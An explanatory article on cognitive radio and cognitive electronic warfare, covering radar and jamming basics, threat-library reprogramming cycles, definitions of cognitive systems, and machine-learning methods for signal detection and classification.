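# Cognitive radio and cognitive electronic warfare: how they work, and the problems of control, predictability and verification

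## How radio, radar and jamming work, and why fixed threat libraries fell behind

Electronic warfare is the military use of the electromagnetic spectrum to find and disrupt an opponent's radio and radar signals, and to keep one's own equipment working while the opponent tries to do the same. US documents now often call it electromagnetic warfare. For most of its history, the equipment has relied on a stored list of known signals, which specialists on the ground write and update between missions. Cognitive electronic warfare equipment does part of that work itself, using machine learning to interpret signals and adjust its response during a mission. Cognitive radio is the related field, both civilian and military, in which a radio adapts its transmissions to the conditions around it. In defence, both make it harder to know how much a person can still control when decisions take less than a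 second, and how much testing can show about a system that keeps changing afterwards. Armed forces want such equipment largely because the stored lists now take too long to update.

### Waveforms and samples

Radios and radars use the radio-frequency part of the spectrum, which is lower in frequency than infrared and visible light. A radio transmitter sends a message by varying a wave's strength, frequency or phase (position within its cycle) in a pattern the receiver can decode. A transmission's waveform is its shape in frequency, time and power.

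A radar uses the same waves to measure distance. It sends out a pulse and times the reflection. A pulse that returns after 200 microseconds has travelled 60 km at the speed of light, there and back, so the object is 30 km away. In *Cognitive RF Systems*, Haigh (2026) distinguishes a radar, which receives its own echoes, from a radio, which receives what others transmit.

Modern receivers measure the incoming wave, often millions of times a second, and record each measurement as a pair of numbers called an I/Q sample. I (in-phase) is the part of the signal that lines up with a reference wave inside the receiver, and Q (quadrature) is the part that lines up with the same reference shifted by a quarter of a cycle. Together they give the signal's strength and phase. If I is 3 and Q is 4, the strength is √(3² + 4²) = 5 and the phase is about 53 degrees. A series of samples also gives the frequency.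 If the phase advances by 90 degrees from each sample to the next, at a million samples a second, the signal is 250 kHz above the reference.

A software-defined radio converts a signal into a stream of numbers, then uses software for the filtering and decoding that used to need dedicated circuits. The US military's SPEAKeasy project of the early 1990s aimed to imitate more than ten existing radios with one programmable set. Radar also moved to software, which made radars harder to recognise.

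### Why distance matters

Transmitted power spreads out as it travels. At a distance R it covers an area proportional to R², so the power that reaches a receiver falls as 1/R², and doubling the length of a radio link cuts the received power to a quarter. A radar pulse weakens by 1/R² on the way to the target, which scatters back a small part of what hits it, and that part weakens by 1/R² again on the way back. The echo's power therefore falls as 1/R⁴, and doubling the distance to the target cuts it to a sixteenth.

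If the target carries a jammer, the jammer's signal travels only one way, so doubling the distance cuts its strength at the radar to a quarter, while the echo falls to a sixteenth. For example, using invented numbers, a radar that receives 16 units of echo and 4 units of jamming at 20 km would receive one unit of each at 40 km. At 80 km it would receive a sixteenth of a unit of echo and a quarter of a unit of jamming. A weak jammer can therefore interfere with a powerful radar at long range, but its advantage shrinks as the two come closer.

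A radio link loses less signal with distance than a radar does, because the wanted signal, like the jamming, travels only one way. In another invented example, two radios are 5 km apart, and a stationary jammer causes as much interference as the receiving radio can tolerate. If the transmitting radio moves to 10 km away, its signal at the receiver falls to a quarter and the link fails. The pair can make up for this loss by raising the transmitter's power fourfold, or by sending each bit for four times as long, which cuts the data rate by three quarters. They can also move to a frequency that the jammer does not cover.

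Jamming can use noise or deception. Noise jamming raises the background until the receiver can no longer pick out the wanted signal. Deception supplies a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine, which can make an aircraft appear in the wrong place on a radar operator's display. Operators can usually tell that noise is present, even when they can do little about it. A successful deception gives no such warning, but it requires more knowledge of the victim because the false signal has to resemble what the victim's receiver is built to accept.

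### The three parts of electronic warfare

Military doctrine sorts this activity into support, protection and attack. U.S. Air Force doctrine defines electronic support as action to "search for, intercept, identify, and locate or localize sources" of radiation, for immediate threat recognition, targeting and planning. Signals intelligence may collect the same emissions, but the doctrine distinguishes the two mainly by what the data are for.

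Electronic protection keeps one's own systems working, as when the radio in the example changes frequency, while electronic attack disrupts an opponent's. In practice, the boundaries are looser than these definitions suggest. *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023), a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, also counts flares and evasive tactics as protection.

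Electronic protection and electronic attack both depend on electronic support. An aircraft that misidentifies a radar will probably choose the wrong response. For decades, aircraft identified radars using a threat library.

### The threat library and its cycle

Early radars were easy to recognise because their circuits allowed little variation in the signal. Chain Home, the British network that began operating in 1938, sent 25 pulses a second, each 20 microseconds long, at 20 to 30 MHz, and its hardware fixed those values. A receiver could reduce such a signal to a few figures (average frequency, pulse rate, pulse length), which an operator could look up. Vedula and colleagues call this a "memory game". Operators first searched printed tables. Later, software made the comparison, and the tables became a mission data file, the threat library that ground crews load onto an aircraft before it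 flies.

An invented entry in a threat library might list a frequency between 9.0 and 9.2 GHz, 1,000 pulses a second and a pulse length of one microsecond, then name a radar and include an instruction to warn the pilot. Real entries can need dozens of parameters. The library also has to cover emitters that don't belong to an enemy. The Department of the Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2026), the manual for this work, distinguishes adversary, other foreign military, US military and commercial emitters, because the aircraft's equipment has to tell all of them apart.

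Vedula and colleagues divided the cycle of writing and updating threat library entries into eight steps and asked the people who do the work how long each step takes.

| Step | What happens | Best case | Usual | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | A sensor records the signal | 24 hours | Days to months | Years |
| Process | Software converts the recording and picks out known signals | Seconds | Seconds | Minutes |
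| Analyse | Analysts sort through what the software could not identify | Real time to 1 hour | 1–4 days | 3 months |
| Share | Staff store the result where others can reach it | Minutes | 4 hours | 3 days |
| Characterise | Analysts gather the intelligence and model the emitter | Days | 1 month | 6 months |
| Write | Programmers produce the library entry and response | Within 1 week | 6 months | Analysts never find the intelligence |
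| Test | Engineers run simulations, laboratory tests and flights | F-16: 9 months | F-16: a year; F-35: half a year | F-16: two years; F-35: one year |
| Load | Maintainers install the update on each aircraft | 48 hours | 72 hours | 18 months, or never |

These are estimates the RAND team gathered in interviews, not measured times. The long testing times must come mostly from changes to an aircraft's own code, its operational flight program, which needs security checks and airworthiness certification. Testing a change to the library alone takes hours, so programmers sometimes work around a fault in the code by changing the library, which makes the software harder to change later.

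Experts whom the RAND team interviewed estimated that a non-routine library update for a single known threat takes weeks or months at best. The Department of the Air Force manual, however, requires urgent changes to reach the field within 72 hours and reprogramming centres to work around the clock on emergency changes until they are finished. Part of the gap arises because the manual counts a centre's target time for releasing an urgent change from the moment someone validates the need for it. By then, the slowest and least predictable work, capturing and understanding the signal, may already be done. Urgent updates are also faster when threat data already exist from another region.

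### Why the cycle broke down

The library works as long as an emitter's signal stays the same, but a software-defined radar can change its signal. If the radar in the invented entry switches from 1,000 pulses a second to an irregular pattern, the receiver finds no match or identifies it as something else. According to Vedula and colleagues, such radars can generate waveforms that nobody has recorded before and shift between them rapidly. Some spread their power so thinly across frequencies that older warning receivers do not detect them. Others hop between frequencies in ways that resemble commercial communications, and many are mobile, so a map of known sites is less useful than it was.

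The concern predates the RAND study. According to C4ISRNet's *What is the difference between adaptive and cognitive electronic warfare* (2016), the US Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists, carried out a study that year titled "Responding to Uncertain or Adaptive Threats in Electronic Warfare". Its abstract cited adversaries' adoption of software-defined architectures and digital signal processing. The board's findings are advisory and don't bind the Air Force, but the study is evidence of what informed people worried about in 2016.

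Vedula and colleagues estimated that the Air Force would need to reprogram its systems in times "on the order of seconds to minutes" in the hardest case, tracking an advanced and adaptive air defence during a conflict. They thought a year or more could be enough for slowly changing threats in peacetime, weeks to months for priority threats in peacetime, and hours or days for simpler threats in wartime. They based these figures on interviews, doctrine and worked scenarios. Their claim is about what threats "can or soon could" do, and nobody has published measurements of opposing radars that would test it. Even if the exact figures are wrong, a reprogramming cycle that takes weeks is too slow against an opponent who changes waveform within a single mission.

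Slow updates are only part of the problem. Analysts cannot write an entry for a waveform that no one has observed. A mission data file can also describe only the kinds of characteristics and responses that its designers provided for. Anything else needs new code, which sends the update back through the slowest part of the cycle.

### What has changed since

The update cycle has become faster since the RAND team finished its research in September 2021, shortly after the Air Force set up the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing to speed it up. In 2023 the wing's commander, Colonel Joshua Koslov, told reporters that the Air Force had been updating F-15s and B-52s every quarter and that his "moonshot" was three hours (Breaking Defense, 2023). In that time a front-line unit has to send back its data, and the wing has to analyse them, work out a response and produce new files in several formats. By June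 2024 Koslov claimed that more than half of the 70 systems his wing handles were at or below the three-hour mark (Losey, 2024, *US Air Force says it's on verge of rapid electronic warfare updates*). Older equipment with bespoke software is much harder to update that quickly, and Koslov told Breaking Defense that the turnaround time would "always depend on the system".

Tinker Air Force Base's *AWACS demonstrates historic firsts, receives and processes in-air EW updates in minutes* describes a trial in which an E-3G radar aircraft sent its data to specialists on the ground, who corrected its file and returned it within an hour for loading in flight. Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025) reports that Koslov's successor, Colonel Larry Fenner, said the wing had in some cases halved the time it takes to reprogram waveforms.

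These figures all come from the organisation that does the work, and no outside body has publicly checked them. If accurate, they are much shorter than RAND's weeks or months, but still much longer than minutes. They also depend on a working link to a reprogramming centre, which an opponent with jammers will try to block. People remain involved throughout the process. DVIDS's *ACC command team gets inside look at Air Force’s EMSO wing* (2026) describes airmen validating and verifying mission data files in March 2026.

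Vedula and colleagues doubted that automating individual steps could ever bring the whole cycle down to minutes, because the delay would move to whichever step still waited for people, computers or data. They recommended working towards machine learning aboard the aircraft and keeping a modified version of the library alongside it.

### Learning before use and during use

Machine learning replaces some hand-written rules with a model that a computer fits to examples. To train a classifier, which is a model that assigns labels, engineers give it many recordings of signals, each with the correct label. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly match those labels. The classifier can then label a signal that matches no recording exactly, but it will also label a signal unlike anything in its training, perhaps wrongly.

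In reinforcement learning, a program tries an action, receives a numerical reward for the result, and comes to favour actions that have led to higher rewards. For a radio under jamming, the action might be switching channels, and the reward might be the share of messages that get through.

When a system learns before use, engineers can train its model on large collections of data, freeze it and test the frozen version. A system that learns during use, called in-mission learning, keeps adjusting its model or its choices based on what it has just observed, often from very few examples and on a small onboard computer. Haigh describes a design that combines the two. Engineers train a large neural network (a model with many layers of adjustable numbers) before the mission, then fix nearly all of it and leave only a small final stage to retrain in the air.

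## What makes a radio, radar or jammer cognitive

Haigh uses "cognitive" only for systems that keep learning once they are in use. Other engineers use it more loosely, sometimes for any radar that adjusts its own transmissions. The term was adopted first in radio, then in radar, then in electronic warfare, and the people who adopted it in each field were trying to solve a different problem.

### Mitola's radio for the user

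Joseph Mitola, an engineer at the US research organisation MITRE, proposed the cognitive radio in a 1999 article. His doctoral thesis, *Cognitive Radio* (Mitola, 2000), defined it as the point at which handheld devices and their networks can detect a user's communication needs in a given situation and provide radio services to meet them. In one of his examples, a user wants to send a two-megabyte file within two minutes for less than five dollars. The device reports that a fast enough connection would cost seven dollars, and the user decides to pay.

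Mitola also wanted the radio to hold a description of its own parts. A digital phone of the time contained an equaliser, a filter that corrects for copies of the signal that arrive late after bouncing off buildings. The filter's settings showed how many such copies there were, but the phone couldn't respond to a query about them because its software had no record of what an equaliser was for.

Mitola's radio runs through a cycle of five stages, observe, orient, plan, decide and act, and learns during several of them. In the orient stage it sorts events by urgency. It acts immediately on a power failure, skips planning if it loses a network signal, and takes an ordinary incoming message through every stage. The radio does its heavier learning while nobody is using it, and refers what it can't resolve to the user, the network or a designer. Mitola built a prototype, CR1, and ran it in a simulated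 environment.

In his thesis, Mitola graded radios from level 0, which is pre-programmed, to level 8. A level 1 radio chooses a frequency band and protocol to meet a goal, which he thought hand-written rules could manage. Levels 2 to 5 add awareness of the user's situation and of the radio's own structure, then planning and negotiation. Only levels 6 to 8 require machine learning. At those levels the radio learns how its surroundings behave, revises its plans when they change and, at the highest level, proposes new protocols to other radios. But Mitola also wrote in a footnote that "cognitive" refers to a "self-aware learning system", so people on both sides of the disagreement over whether learning is essential can quote him.

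One of Mitola's examples shows why learning is difficult even without an opponent. A radio learns that reflections near a football stadium spoil fast transmissions, so it uses a low data rate there. A renovation then changes the reflections. If the radio always uses the low rate, it never learns that the high rate now works. Some radio has to try the high rate occasionally, at the risk of losing data.

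### Haykin's closed loop

Simon Haykin, of McMaster University in Canada, shifted attention from the user to the spectrum. His 2005 paper on cognitive radio described a system that learns from its radio surroundings and adjusts its power, frequency and modulation in real time. The system's two aims were reliable communication whenever the user needs it and efficient use of the spectrum.

A year later, in *Cognitive radar*, Haykin named three ingredients of a cognitive radar: signal processing that learns from the radar's interactions with its surroundings, feedback from the receiver to the transmitter, and a Bayesian approach to detection. The Bayesian approach keeps a probability for each possibility and updates it as echoes arrive. Even a weak echo affects those probabilities, whereas a simpler radar would discard it for falling below a threshold.

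Since the early 1960s, adaptive radars have used what they measure to improve the processing of received signals, according to *Cognitive radars* by Greco, Gini and colleagues. The main departure in cognitive radar was to also use those measurements to change what the radar sends next, including the frequency, pulse shape, pulse rate and power. Bats similarly adjust the length and rate of their calls to the distance and speed of their prey. Control by feedback is a much older idea than cognitive radar. *Overview of Cognitive Radar* (Gurbuz, 2019) connects it with cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which Norbert Wiener named in 1948.

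Haykin set a demanding standard for calling a radar cognitive. *Control theoretic approach to tracking radar*, by Haykin, Zia and colleagues, lists four essentials from the 2006 paper: Bayesian filtering in the receiver, planning ahead in the transmitter, memory, and feedback around the whole system. It describes its own tracking radar as only a "first step towards cognition".

### Haigh and Andrusenko's opponent

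The idea had reached electronic warfare by 2016, when a C4ISRNet article distinguished cognitive electronic warfare from adaptive electronic warfare. Karen Haigh and Julia Andrusenko published their book *Cognitive Electronic Warfare* in 2021. Its second edition (Haigh and Andrusenko, 2025) covers all three parts of electronic warfare and discusses learning on small onboard computers during a mission. Haigh summarizes a cognitive system as one that perceives its environment, reasons about it, acts to achieve a goal, and learns. She adds that a cognitive radio-frequency system should understand and predict its surroundings, learn from its own actions, and do all this fast enough to matter to the mission.

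In an invented example of the loop, a radio is designed to keep its link. It normally delivers 95% of its messages on channel 4, but the figure suddenly drops to 40%.

- **Perceive:** the receiver measures strong noise across channel 4 and very little on channel 9.
- **Reason:** the wanted signal is as strong as before, so the software rates jamming as more likely than a fault or a hill in the way. It estimates that channel 9 would deliver 90% of messages.
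- **Act:** the radio moves to channel 9.
- **Learn:** within three seconds the noise appears there too, and only half the messages get through. The software compares the 90% it predicted with the 50% it observed, lowers its estimate for channel 9, and raises its estimate of the chance that the jammer follows.

Each system closes the loop by comparing expected effects with observed ones, but the three kinds of system observe effects differently. A radio can get a report from the receiver at the other end of the link, and a radar gets its own echo. A jammer gets no such report, so its software has to infer the effect from what the opponent's equipment does next, which may have some other cause.

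Haigh distinguishes the fields by saying that cognitive radio and radar "handle adversity", while cognitive electronic warfare "handles adversaries". Rain and hills can weaken a radio link, but they don't react when the radio changes channel. A crowded band is a less clear case, because other adaptive radios may react to the change, though they aren't trying to defeat it. A jammer may be trying to do so, and its operator may change tactics once the radio's habits become apparent. What the radio learned from earlier channel changes may then be a poor guide to the next one.

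This distinction applies better to situations than to equipment. A military cognitive radio faces an adversary when it is jammed, and its defensive moves then count as electronic protection. An early magazine article, *Cognitive Radio*, reported that Mitola was already working with the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) on battlefield radios that could detect and evade jamming. He warned that handheld devices might need a decade to gain enough processing power and memory.

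### Automatic, adaptive, autonomous

The same invented radio shows how "cognitive" differs from "automatic" and "adaptive". An automatic version follows a fixed instruction to move to the next channel on the list when more than half the messages fail. An adaptive version measures every channel and picks the quietest, so its settings change with conditions, but the rule for choosing stays as the designers wrote it. A cognitive version, in Haigh's sense, can change the rule. After several failures on channel 9, it may avoid that channel even when it measures quietest.

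A system is autonomous if it acts without a person approving each action, whether or not it is cognitive. All three versions could be autonomous, and the cognitive one could instead recommend a channel and wait for an operator. Haigh's description of the goal includes "minimal human supervision", so in her usage cognitive systems are usually autonomous too. But a rule that covered only learning systems would leave out a jammer that acts alone on fixed instructions.

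Radar engineers often draw the line between adaptive and cognitive differently. Greco and colleagues call a radar adaptive if it adjusts only its receiver, and cognitive if it also adjusts its transmitter. A radar that moves to the quietest channel by a fixed rule could therefore count as cognitive, though Haigh's definition would make it adaptive. The standard definition from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), reproduced in Gurbuz (2025), *Cognitive Process Modeling*, is closer to Haigh's. It describes a radar that "learns to adapt" both its operating and its processing parameters, possibly over long periods. Gurbuz also gives a definition by the radar engineer Alfonso Farina, which requires a perception-action cycle, memory, attention and intelligence. In practice, writers don't always separate the terms. Microwave Journal's *Cognitive Radar* labels one example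 architecture both "fully adaptive" and "cognitive".

### Three scales

Horne, Ritchie and Griffiths argue in *Proposed Ontology for Cognitive Radar Systems* that engineers should grade radars by how much cognition they show, instead of sorting them into cognitive and not cognitive. Several such scales exist besides Mitola's. *Cognitive Radar and Classification*, from the German radar research institute Fraunhofer FHR, uses a three-layer model of human performance, with continuous adaptive signal processing in the bottom layer.

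Haigh rates systems on three scales. Situation assessment runs from looking a signal up in stored data, through combining several sources, to inferring what an emitter's operator intends. Decision making runs from a lookup table, through choices that take account of the mission, to choices that adapt as conditions change. Machine learning runs from coping with known conditions, through changing ones, to unknown ones. She advises taking small steps along whichever scale a mission needs. A single grade would hide the fact that a system can be far along one scale and at the bottom of another.

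Here is where some borderline systems fall:

| System | How it assesses the situation | How it decides | Whether it learns in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio hopping on a fixed schedule | It doesn't | Preset sequence | No |
| Wi-Fi that avoids radar | Checks for radar pulses | Fixed rule: leave the channel | No |
| IEEE 802.22 network | Combines sensing, location and a database | Picks from the free channels | Not required |
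| Tracking filter | Estimates position and speed from echoes | Makes no decision by itself | Updates estimates, usually not its model |
| Neural classifier frozen before the mission | Labels signals, including some new ones | Makes no decision by itself | No |
| Aircraft with a new library each flight | Lookup | Lookup | No; people on the ground do |
| Classifier that retrains in flight | Labels signals and can add new types | Depends on the rest of the system | Yes |

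### Civilian spectrum sharing

A radio that hops between frequencies on a fixed schedule does not sense its surroundings, so it makes the same hops whether or not other signals are present. It can still be hard to jam, and may look highly responsive from outside.

Wi-Fi in parts of the 5 GHz band senses its surroundings because it shares the band with weather and military radars. Under US rules, an access point must listen for radar for a minute before it uses one of these channels. If it later detects a radar, it must leave the channel within ten seconds and stay off it for 30 minutes. A network follows the same procedure even after detecting the same radar every morning for a year.

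IEEE 802.22, a standard published in 2011, is harder to classify. It lets rural broadband networks use television channels that no broadcaster occupies locally. A base station finds its position by satellite and checks a database for free channels there. Customers' equipment also listens for broadcasters and reports back. A quick check takes less than a millisecond per channel, and if it detects a possible broadcast signal, a finer check follows that takes about 25 milliseconds. The base station then decides whether to stay on the channel or move. Engineers usually describe 802.22 as the first cognitive radio standard for networks of this kind. It combines information in a way that simple radar avoidance does not, but its procedure does not require the network to get better at choosing channels.

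Scientific American's *Cognitive Radio* described a more ambitious civilian device that would build its own database of how best to operate in different places and at different times of day. That would be learning in Haigh's sense, because after a month's experience the device could make a different choice from the same measurements.

Greco and colleagues describe a radar that does this on a small scale. It shares channels with a communications system that has priority, and it can't check whether a channel is free at the moment it transmits. It therefore predicts, using this sum:

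*chance of a free channel = (chance it was free × chance a free channel stays free) + (chance it was busy × chance a busy channel becomes free)*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is an 80% chance that the channel was free in the last interval. Free channels stay free 90% of the time, and busy ones become free 30% of the time. The probability that the channel is free now is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. In one set of simulations, the radar transmitted only when this probability exceeded 0.65, so it would transmit here.

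The radar also keeps re-estimating how often channels change, using its latest observations. If it finds that free channels now stay free only 60% of the time, the probability that the channel will be free falls to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54, and the radar stays silent. Its action changes because its model has changed, even though its information about the last interval is the same as before.

Over 1,000 simulated runs, this radar collided with the other user much less often than a radar that always transmits, and missed fewer openings than one that never transmits. Both are easy baselines to beat. The simulation used a simple two-state model of the other user, who did not try to mislead the radar, so in Haigh's terms it was a test against adversity.

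### Updating an estimate and changing a model

A tracking filter, the part of a radar that follows a moving target, also revises its numbers constantly. For example, it might estimate that an aircraft is 30 km away and approaching at 200 metres a second, and predict a distance of 29.8 km one second later. If the next echo indicates 29.7 km, the filter takes a value between the two, corrects the speed, and predicts again. These updates improve its estimates for this aircraft but don't change how it treats the next one. Greco and colleagues' radar differs because it revises its model of how channels behave in general.

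The boundary is less firm than this suggests. A designer can add an unknown feature of the model, such as how sharply aircraft tend to turn, to the quantities the filter estimates. The filter then does learn, though narrowly. Someone assessing the system needs to know which quantities can change and how far, and can't tell this from the name "filter".

The frozen classifier from the previous section is the reverse case. It was built with machine learning but does not learn in flight, so it will make the same mistake on the same signal on the hundredth flight as on the first.

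An aircraft that receives a new threat library between flights behaves differently from one flight to the next, but the learning takes place on the ground. If aircraft, analysts and programmers count as one system, that system perceives, reasons, acts and learns, with people involved at most stages. Faster updates, such as the one sent to the E-3G in flight, bring this process closer in speed to learning on board the aircraft. People still have more control over it, because somebody has the chance to check the new file before the aircraft uses it.

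Learning in flight doesn't by itself make a system cognitive. Suppose a classifier retrains its final stage to recognise a new radar, and the aircraft then looks up its response in a fixed table. The aircraft has learned from a signal, but not from the effects of its response. By Haigh's account, a fully cognitive version would also detect that the response had failed and lower its estimate of how well it would work next time.

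### Whether a cognitive system has to learn after deployment

Haigh argues that learning is essential because exceptions are normal in radio-frequency work, and a rare signal may prove lethal before anyone has observed it several times. A system that can only use what its designers foresaw will eventually meet something it can't handle, however sophisticated its reasoning. The Wireless Innovation Forum's *Cognitive Radio*, from an industry body, likewise defines a radio that "learns from its experiences", though it notes that the term has acquired several meanings.

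Much of the radar literature, however, treats the feedback loop as the defining feature. The IEEE Aerospace and Electronic Systems Society's *Cognitive Radar*, a lecture summary, calls the perception-action cycle the "main element" because it lets a radar learn information about a target and adapt its transmissions. "Learn" here can simply mean "find out", as when the tracking filter locates an aircraft. Microwave Journal names transmitter adaptation and the use of stored knowledge as the two main novelties, and a system could have both without revising its rules. There is also a practical argument for calling such a system cognitive, since a radio that chooses well from options its designers have tested may do most of what a mission requires.

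Haigh's own scales allow for intermediate systems, so the disagreement is partly about how far along them a system must be to count as cognitive. The stricter usage gives a buyer or reviewer more definite information. Under the looser one, a product can be called "cognitive" even if it never learns after delivery; 802.22 is an example among published standards. It is unclear how many military products fit that description, since there appears to be no public survey of them.

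The distinction matters for oversight because a frozen system in the field is still the version that engineers tested. It may behave badly in conditions the tests left out, but engineers can reproduce the fault and correct it. Once a system learns in use, two aircraft that left the factory identical may respond differently to the same signal. Haigh concludes that testers then have to assess how the system learns, as well as what it had learned by the time of the test.

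Systems that learn also differ in whether they keep and share what they learn. If a system discards what it has learned when the aircraft lands, every mission begins from the tested version, and any drift lasts a few hours at most. If the system keeps it, as the IEEE definition's "extended time periods" would allow, its behaviour can move steadily further from what anyone approved. If aircraft share what they learn, an error that one picks up from a misleading signal can reach the others before a person has looked at it.

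## Situation assessment: working out who is transmitting and why

A cognitive system can respond only to signals it has noticed and interpreted. In situation assessment, the system uses received signals to judge what is transmitting, what it is doing and what it may do next. Haigh divides this work into tasks that include detection, classification, identifying the particular transmitter, spotting anomalies, combining sources and recognising intent. Mistakes carry forward from one task to the next. If the software merges the pulses of two radars, for instance, it will then try to classify a radar that doesn't exist.

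### Detecting a signal

The simplest detector measures power. It takes N samples, works out the power of each, and compares the average with a threshold:

*average power = (1/N) × the sum of (I² + Q²) over the N samples*

If the average exceeds the threshold, the detector reports a signal. *Noncoherent Detection of Constant-Envelope Signals for Mobile Edge Applications* (2025) analyses the two errors this rule can produce. A false alarm occurs when fluctuating noise power exceeds the threshold with no signal present. A missed detection occurs when a signal is too weak to raise the average above the threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed detections but increases false alarms.

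How costly that trade is depends on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is the signal's power divided by the noise power. Engineers usually give it in decibels (dB). At 0 dB the two are equal, at 10 dB the signal is ten times as strong as the noise, and at −10 dB it is a tenth as strong. For weak signals, *An Efficient Blind Detection of OFDM Signals with Unknown Parameters* (2026) gives this approximation:

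*chance of detection ≈ Q(Q⁻¹(chance of a false alarm) − √N × SNR)*

Here Q(x) is the chance that a random value from a standard bell curve exceeds x, and Q⁻¹ is its inverse. In an invented example, a radio takes 1,000 samples to check a frequency for a signal at −10 dB. If its designers accept false alarms 1% of the time, it detects the signal about 80% of the time. Accepting 10% raises detection to 97%. Taking 2,000 samples instead raises it to 98% with false alarms still at 1%, but the check takes twice as long. At twice the distance, where the signal is a quarter as strong, the radio would need 16 times as many samples to do equally well.

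A receiver never has an exact value for its own noise power, so some signals are too faint to detect however long it listens, even though the formula implies otherwise. Suppose the noise power could be anywhere from 0.95 to 1.05 units and a signal adds 0.03. A measured average of 1.03 could then be noise alone, and taking more samples would only make that average more precise. Engineers call this limit the SNR wall. *SNR-Walls in Eigenvalue-based Spectrum Sensing* (Bollig, Disch and colleagues, 2016) proved that a more elaborate detector, which had seemed to escape the limit, also has a wall once its designers allow for uncertainty in how the noise varies with frequency.

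*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) notes that better detectors need more advance knowledge of the signal. A matched filter, for example, needs a copy of the expected waveform to compare with the samples. The paper also notes that the power detector performs poorly on signals spread thinly across many frequencies. A radar that spreads its power in a pattern nobody has recorded is therefore hard for either detector to find.

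### Separating overlapping signals

In a busy area, pulses from many radars reach the receiver in a single stream. The software typically records each pulse's time of arrival, frequency, length, direction and strength. It then has to sort the pulses by transmitter, a task called de-interleaving.

Older methods look for regular timing. Suppose one radar sends a pulse every 700 microseconds and another every 1,000. The combined stream looks irregular, but a count of the gaps between all pairs of pulses has peaks at 700, 1,000 and their multiples. The method works less well when a radar deliberately varies its intervals or the receiver misses pulses.

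*Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings* (Agnihotri and Kaur, 2026) describes a neural network that converts each pulse into a list of 128 numbers. The network is trained to produce similar lists for pulses from the same radar. A separate program then groups similar lists without knowing how many radars there are, and can leave stray pulses ungrouped. In one comparison, encoding the pulses' arrival times instead of just their order raised the F1 score from 0.37 to 0.87. F1 measures how complete the groups are and how free they are of pulses that don't belong, and a perfect score is 1.

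The full test, which was harder, used the Turing Synthetic Radar Dataset, released by the Alan Turing Institute in Britain. It had 1,849 windows of 256 pulses, with an average of about nine active radars in each window. The best version scored 0.58, so the groups that would be passed to the next stage contained many errors. Researchers rely on simulated pulses because recordings of real military radars are usually secret. That secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to know how well such a score predicts performance in the field.

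Sorting pulses helps little if two signals overlap too closely for the receiver to measure them separately. *Blind Source Separation of Radar Signals in Time Domain Using Deep Learning* (2025) proposes using neural networks to separate the raw samples first.

### Classifying the type of signal

A receiver that has isolated a communications signal can try to identify its modulation, the way the transmitter varies the wave to carry a message. Two common types are QPSK, which switches the wave between four phases, and 8PSK, which uses eight. Engineers traditionally hand-picked features for this task, such as cumulants, which are statistics that describe how the samples scatter.

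O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy (2016), in *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks*, gave a neural network the raw I/Q samples instead. It works in four steps:

1. Software cuts the signal into windows of 128 samples and arranges each as two rows, one for I and one for Q.
2. The first layer slides small filters, each a set of three numbers, along the rows. A filter of −1, 0 and 1 gives a large output where the values are rising. On samples of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 it gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.
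3. The second layer combines the filter outputs from both rows, so it can respond to patterns that involve I and Q together, such as a change of phase.
4. The remaining layers turn these patterns into 11 scores, one for each type of modulation. A function called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the largest gives the answer.

Training sets the numbers in the filters, so nobody has to choose them.

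The team tested the network on simulated signals at SNRs from −20 to +20 dB. At low SNR, it performed as well as the engineers' features did on signals 2.5 to 5 dB stronger. Above about 5 dB, the two approaches performed similarly. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable. For example, a short stretch of 8PSK that happens to use only four of its phases looks the same as QPSK. The paper also reports 87.4% accuracy across all SNRs, which is hard to reconcile with its own figure of around 50% at −6 dB, or with later results on similar data.

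Those later results mostly average about 60% accuracy. *A Lightweight Deep Learning Model for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) reports average accuracies of 61% to 64% and maximums of 91% to 98% on three datasets from the RadioML family, which grew out of O'Shea's work. *Cross-Validated Cross-Channel Self-Attention and Denoising for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2026) reports an average of 62.6% on one of the same datasets. The averages are low mainly because the tests include many signals far weaker than the noise.

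*Deep Meets Classical* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) breaks the figures down by SNR. At or below 0 dB, its small neural network was right 33.6% of the time, against 24.1% for the best classifier using cumulants. At 6 dB and above, the cumulant classifier did better, with 84.3% against 76.2%. Combining a network with a cumulant classifier gave 55.8% overall. Below about −10 dB, the accuracy of every method was close to that of guessing, which would be right one time in 11. *Deep Learning-Based Automatic Modulation Classification Using GRU Networks* (Tokluoglu and Keresteci, 2026) reports a much higher 55.3% at −10 dB, rising to 98.5% at 15 dB. Such figures are comparable only if the tests use the same set of modulations and signal length.

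Yin and colleagues also took the classifiers they had trained on clean data and changed the test signals in ways that different equipment or surroundings might. The combined classifier's accuracy fell by between 8 and 24 percentage points:

| Change to the test signals | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| Sampling rate wrong by 1% | 48% |
| A second, delayed copy of the signal, as from a reflection | 47% |
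| Extra noise, a quarter as strong as the signal | 46% |
| Extra noise, half as strong as the signal | 36% |
| Small error in the receiver's tuning | 35% |
| Tuning error twice as large | 32% |

The team used a small training set, so a larger or more varied one might reduce these losses. But *RIS-MAE* (2025) notes that researchers train and test most such models on a single dataset, which would hide the problem. Accuracy on simulated data is probably best treated as an upper estimate of a receiver's accuracy in the field.

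### Identifying the individual transmitter

Two radios of the same model differ slightly because no factory makes identical parts. One may transmit at a slightly different frequency, or with a small imbalance between its in-phase (I) and quadrature (Q) components. A receiver could use these imperfections to identify a radio it detected yesterday at another location, even if the radio transmits no identifier. Engineers call this specific emitter identification, or radio-frequency fingerprinting.

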